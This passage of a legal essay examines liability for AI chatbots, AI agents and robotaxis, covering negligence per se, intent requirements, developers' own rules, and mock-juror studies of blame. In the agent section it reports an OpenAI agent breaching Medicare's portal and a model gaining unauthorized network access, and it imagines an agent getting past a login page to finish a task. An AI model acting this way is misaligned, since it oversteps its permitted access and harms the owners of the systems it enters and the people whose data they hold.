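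The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST, argues against strict liability for AI because courts can't know its full consequences and might discourage systems that are "on net, vastly beneficial". But the same lack of knowledge makes it hard to show that a particular chatbot is beneficial on balance. A court can still read the transcript and compare the chatbot's replies with what a sensible person would have said. That comparison doesn't require statistics, and it is usually the only one available for chatbots.

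### Rules that suit a chatbot

Negligence per se works best when a rule covers conduct that a court can see in the transcript and protects an identifiable group from a particular harm. Duties towards minors often meet both conditions. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. A court could check the logs for the reminder. A claimant would still have to prove causation, and it may be hard to show that one more reminder would have prevented a suicide.

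Bans on particular content, such as the EU's ban on nudification apps, are easier to link to an injury because the forbidden picture is itself the harm. In *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, Bloomberg Government expects other states to adapt Kentucky's claims to their own consumer protection laws, privacy laws, and rules for online services that children use. Unlike a red-light rule, some of those laws apply only if the company knows that the user is a child. A developer that never checks ages may then be in a better legal position than one that does, unless the statute also covers what the company should have known.

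### Crimes that require intent

Section 401(a) of California's Penal Code makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person to commit suicide. Lines argues that a person who wrote him the same messages as ChatGPT would face prosecution. He uses the statute only in his unfair competition claim, which can win him a refund of his subscription and an injunction. It would be awkward as the basis for a negligence claim, because he would have to show that somebody acted deliberately, and no OpenAI employee chose those words or knew about the conversation.

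AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, raise the same problem. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September and that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

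Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code forbids unauthorised access to restricted data, but only if the person intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to gather health statistics, and it gets past a login page to finish the job. The engineer did not intend that. The agent may have pursued access quite methodically, but the law does not treat software as a person who can commit a crime. So there may be no offence, even though a human who did the same thing would plainly have committed one. A US claimant relying on a similar statute would then have no breach on which to base negligence per se. (Australian courts don't use that doctrine, so a claimant there would need another route anyway.)

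The result can change once a company knows what its agents do. Under Australian law, a court can attribute intention to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated an offence. In August 2026 the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Altman about an experimental OpenAI model that had gained unauthorised access to several computer networks. They complained of a lack of "reasonable controls or oversight", which is the language of negligence. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) says the group also told OpenAI to stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could run them responsibly. If a company repeats a test after such a warning and another agent breaks in, the company will find it much harder to argue that nobody intended the break-in.

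A claim of ordinary negligence would not require proof of intent. The hospital or agency whose system the agent entered would have to show that OpenAI should have restricted the agent's internet access or watched it more closely. OpenAI might answer that its agents complete millions of tasks without breaking into anything, but how often they force their way past a login page that blocks their task would be more relevant.

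Prosecutors don't have that alternative when a crime requires intent. The Florida Attorney General has announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI over the Florida State University gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. For any offence that requires the company to have intended to help him, prosecutors would have to prove more than that the chatbot gave him useful information.

### When a model breaks its developer's rules

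Developers also write rules for their own models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Negligence per se does not apply when a model breaks these rules, because a company's rules are not a statute.

US courts generally let a jury hear that a defendant broke its own rules, as evidence of what it thought was safe and practical, but they don't treat those rules as the legal standard of care. If they did, a developer that promised to be stricter than the law would be worse off than one that promised nothing, and companies would write fewer rules. The robotaxi company would be in the same position if its manual required its cars to slow down at every green light and one didn't.

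Nelson's family uses OpenAI's standards this way, alleging that detailed, personal medical advice went against the safety measures the company uses to assess its models. OpenAI could reply that no trained model follows its instructions every time. The jury would then want to know how often this model failed to follow them, and the company's test results could help either side. A score of 91% on hard cases is evidence that the company made an effort, but also that it knew the model failed the other 9%.

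Lines criticises the rules themselves. He alleges that Altman cut the time spent on GPT-4o's Model Spec from months to days, and that OpenAI reduced the number of banned topics to two. If that is true, showing that the model followed the Model Spec perfectly wouldn't help OpenAI.

A developer's rules can become binding in other ways. California's SB 53 penalises large developers that violate their own published frameworks on catastrophic risk. Consumer protection law may apply if a company advertises a safeguard it doesn't provide. Florida accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. The state has to prove that this statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, but it doesn't have to prove that any law required the testing.

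## Experiments and surveys on how people judge a breach

Jurors may one day have to decide how much a low failure rate counts in a developer's favour, and psychologists have begun to study how people make such judgments. They have studied how safe people want a system to be, whom people blame after a crash, and whether a broken rule changes what the victim receives. These are separate questions, though easily confused. For example, someone might refuse to ride in a robotaxi until it is a hundred times safer than a human driver and still blame a careless pedestrian who walks in front of one.

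### How safe people want the cars to be

In 2019 Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people about the risks they would accept on the road. Some judged self-driving vehicles and others judged human-driven ones, at various accident rates. The researchers compared the rates that equal shares of each group accepted, and estimated that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundredth of the existing one.

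The fleet in the running example, which is five times as safe as human drivers, would just meet the lower standard. To meet the higher standard, it could injure only one person over twice that distance. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes, which makes its cars about 5.6 times as safe by that measure, also between the two standards.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan looked for the reasons behind such demands in three studies with 4,566 participants, published in 2021. One reason was that most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is safer than the average driver may not seem any safer to them than driving themselves. The researchers found this belief, and a general distrust of algorithms, hard to change.

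These surveys are about whether people would use or allow the cars, and most are several years old. Most participants had never ridden in one of the cars. Their answers don't show how they would decide as jurors after a crash whose victim may never have chosen to go near a robotaxi.

### Whom people blame

Early research on blame mostly concerned cars that a person and a computer drove together. Awad and colleagues (2020) asked almost 5,000 people about crashes in such cars. When the person and the computer both made mistakes, respondents put more of the blame on the person, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* later also put more of the blame on the driver. Participants in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* mainly blamed the driver even when they accepted that he had become less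 able to step in. But a study described in the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* found the opposite.

In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles*, 396 participants judged crashes between vehicles and pedestrians. When the vehicle was fully autonomous, they put little blame on its user and a lot on the manufacturer and the government. However, in seven experiments with 2,668 participants, Zhai, Wang and Liu (*Not in Control, but Liable*) found that people held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than passengers in ordinary taxis. Participants didn't think the occupants had more control over the driving, but they did expect the occupants to foresee what might happen.

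Other experiments compare how people judge a machine and a person who make the same mistake. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) gave 198 people six stories about driving errors that caused crashes. Participants blamed machines more than humans, and they blamed both more for mistakes in simple situations than in complex ones. An ordinary red light in plain view is one of the simplest situations in driving, so this finding is unfavorable to the robotaxi company.

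People do not always judge humans more leniently than machines. In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* (Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2023), participants blamed autonomous vehicles more than humans in five of six scenarios, but blamed the human more in the sixth, where they thought a person could have seen the danger coming. People seem to judge a driver by what they think that kind of driver should have been able to do.

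People may blame a company even when its car did nothing wrong. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported three experiments, with 2,677 participants, about crashes that were the other driver's fault. When the vehicle not at fault was autonomous, participants thought more about how it might have avoided the crash, and they held its maker more liable than a human driver or the maker of a conventional car.

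Professional judges show a similar tendency. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, gave hypothetical cases to 967 trial judges. In one, a taxi hit a pedestrian who was jaywalking while texting. Sunlight reflected off a building had either fooled an autonomous taxi's sensors or distracted a human driver. The judges put 52% of the fault on the taxi when it was autonomous and 43% when a human was driving, according to a summary on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

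That gap of nine percentage points could greatly change the damages. If the pedestrian lost $100,000, a state that simply reduces her damages by her share of the fault would award her $52,000 against the autonomous taxi and $43,000 against the other. Many states, however, award nothing to a claimant who was mostly to blame. There she would still get $52,000 in the first case, where her share was 48%, but nothing in the second, where it was 57%.

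But the pedestrian, not the taxi, broke a traffic rule in this case. The judges also had no fleet record to consider as a reason to treat the autonomous taxi more leniently.

### When the machine itself gets the blame

People sometimes blame the software, even though it can't pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors for *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*. Each read two of four stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. They divided the fault in each story among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

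Of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check, 69 had blamed the AI system in at least one story. In 71 of the 97 judgments that blamed the system, some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user rather than to the company that deployed it. Part of this shift was rescaling, as participants raised everyone's share in proportion to bring the total back to 100%. In 26 judgments, the victim or user gained more than rescaling would explain.

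One participant had put 10% of the fault on the victim, 40% on the company, 35% on the user and 15% on the AI system. Without the AI system, the victim's share rose to 25% and the company's fell to 30%. The victim's damages on a $100,000 loss would drop from $90,000 to $75,000, although her conduct had not changed.

The pedestrian in the robotaxi case is better protected against this than someone who relied on a chatbot's bad advice, because she was crossing with the signal and there was no separate user. The experiment was small, and the participants answered alone, without lawyers to tell them who should be held responsible for the software.

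### Crossing the white line

*Should AI be allowed to break the law* (Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues, January 2026) is the study that comes closest to testing a deliberate breach. Participants in Britain read nine short stories in which a vehicle crossed the line in the middle of the road to avoid a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out, or to get past an obstruction, such as a slow cyclist. In the first experiment, with 129 people, the line was a broken one, so crossing it could be legal. In the second, with 152 other people, it was a solid double line, so crossing it was illegal.

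Some participants read that a human was driving and others that the vehicle was autonomous. The story ended in either a near miss or a collision with minor injuries. Participants rated the driver's blame from 0 to 10.

| Average blame, human and autonomous drivers together | Near miss | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Legal crossing | 2.15 | 3.92 |
| Illegal crossing | 2.90 | 5.49 |

Blame was higher when the crossing was illegal, but the outcome affected blame more than legality did. An illegal crossing that hurt nobody attracted less blame than a legal one that ended in a collision. This roughly fits damages law, which provides no compensation for a breach that injures nobody, but not the way regulators treated Waymo's school bus violations. The legal and illegal crossings were tested in separate experiments, so some of the gap in blame between them might come from differences between the two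 groups of participants.

People gave autonomous vehicles an average blame rating of 4.54 for illegal crossings, compared with 3.86 for human drivers. When the crossing was legal, they blamed the autonomous vehicle more than the human driver only in emergencies. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people judge a legal manoeuvre by how well the driver performed it, but an illegal one by whether the driver should have attempted it at all. The researchers also think people may expect machines in particular to follow rules.

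Their third experiment makes this explanation less convincing. The 171 participants read about vehicles that obeyed the law and stayed in their lane, sometimes with bad results, and still blamed the autonomous vehicles more. The size of the difference is uncertain because the averages given for the two kinds of driver are inconsistent with those for the two kinds of outcome. People may expect an autonomous vehicle to find a way to avoid the harm, whether or not that means breaking a rule.

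*Who's to Blame*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies, with 628 participants, of driving, medical and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted independently. In the first two studies, participants blamed whoever had violated a norm more than whoever had followed it, and a violation increased blame by about the same amount for humans and machines.

Everyone in the white-line experiments read that the driver had "an impeccable safety record", whether the driver was a person or a computer. So a spotless record did not stop people from blaming drivers who broke the law and hit someone. But because every participant read this, the results can't show whether people would have blamed the drivers more without that information.

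The vehicles in those stories also had a reason to cross the line, just as Tedla and her brother had a reason to walk on the wrong side of the highway. People might be much less forgiving of a robotaxi that failed to notice a red light.

### From blame to damages

Blame ratings do not measure the damages a jury would award. If the pedestrian did nothing wrong and the company is the only defendant, the company already bears all the fault, so extra blame cannot increase its share. Jurors' attitudes could still affect whether they find the company liable, how much they award for pain and suffering, and whether they add punitive damages.

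There is some evidence that a promise of safety can increase punitive awards. In an experiment that Rachlinski and Wistrich describe, undergraduates awarded punitive damages more often, and in larger amounts, when a defective fire alarm had caused a fire than when a defective refrigerator had. The alarm was supposed to protect people, so its failure felt like a betrayal. Jurors might react the same way to a robotaxi company that presents its cars as a way to save lives. If so, evidence of the company's excellent record could lead them to award more in punitive damages.

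Evidence about compensation is mixed. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* cites a study in which people thought victims deserved more money when automation rather than a human had caused an equally severe crash. A pilot study of 300 South Koreans found some bias against autonomous vehicles when participants divided the fault, but none when they set damages.

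The Nguyen experiment also tested whether mock jurors adjust their findings to produce the payment they want. Some participants learned that a small change in the percentages could leave the victim with nothing, or make one defendant liable for everything, and a calculator showed them the result. They rarely moved a party's percentage across the threshold that changed the payment. Those who did gave other reasons for the change, so asking jurors afterwards to explain their decisions may not reveal the influence of money.

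### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to vary both a system's safety record and whether it broke a rule. The closest is *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (Cho and colleagues, 2026), the main study that followed the South Korean pilot. Its registered plan is for 6,200 adults to act as mock judges in cases about night-time crashes. Each participant sees six of thirty scenarios, divides the fault and sets an amount for pain and suffering on top of 30 million won in economic losses.

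In the study, the autonomous vehicles are either as good as human drivers at predicting and avoiding accidents or better. In some scenarios, the defendant runs a red light. The design has thirty combinations of two kinds of claimant, three levels of claimant fault and five kinds of defendant, so it should show whether greater ability helps or hurts an autonomous vehicle that has run a red light. The registration, last updated in March 2026, gives no results from the main study.

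Even those results won't isolate the effect of the broken rule, because the claimant is also least at fault in the red-light crashes. Either difference could lead participants to blame the defendant more. A vehicle's ability to avoid accidents also differs from its record, since a capable system can still have a bad history.

A better experiment would keep the driving identical and vary the law. US states differ on whether oncoming drivers on some multi-lane roads must stop for a school bus. Every participant could read about a robotaxi that passes a bus on such a road and injures a child. Half would learn that the state requires a stop there, and half that it doesn't. Within each half, some would learn that the fleet injures people as often as human drivers do, and others that it does so a fifth as often.

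If the good record reduced liability equally in both halves, the breach would not have made people less willing to credit the fleet for safety. If it helped only where passing the bus was legal, people would be treating the rule much as Cardozo did. Another group could see the fleet's record at school buses instead of its overall injury rate, to test whether jurors notice the difference. The researchers should also instruct some participants that an unexcused breach is negligence, since a real jury in many states would hear that instruction.

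Such a study would have to be large. Suppose the good record lowers the share of people who find the company liable by 20 percentage points where passing is legal, but by only 10 where it is illegal. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 780 people in each of the four main groups, or roughly 3,100 in total. They would also need some participants to deliberate in groups, because discussion can change jurors' first reactions.

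### Predicting a verdict and justifying it

Companies and insurers can already use this research. If jurors tend to blame autonomous vehicles more than human drivers, a manufacturer should expect to pay more in settlements and set its prices accordingly. Marchant and Bazzi predicted in 2020 that juries would be harsh. Most later experiments on fully autonomous vehicles support that prediction for fault, but the evidence on damages is less clear.

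Participants in the white-line study were less willing to use an autonomous vehicle after reading about illegal crossings that ended in collisions, but about as willing as before when the same crossings ended in near misses. A fleet could therefore lose public support after a few well-publicised breaches that hurt people, even while its injury rate stayed low. A survey could test Koopman and Widen's prediction that people will reject cars whose harms fall on a vulnerable group.

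These findings don't show what the law should be. The judges who gave the autonomous taxi nine percentage points more of the fault may have been biased against a new technology. Or they may have reasonably thought that a company can design sensors for glare in advance, whereas a person can't help being dazzled. The percentages fit both explanations, so choosing between them requires an argument about what each driver owed the pedestrian.

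Popular opinion can also conflict with the purpose of a rule. Cardozo would not let jurors excuse the buggy's missing lights, so a poll showing that most people would excuse them would hardly prove him wrong. The public's wish for cars a hundred times safer than human drivers also would not make it wise to ban a fleet that is only five times safer, because more people would be hurt without the fleet.
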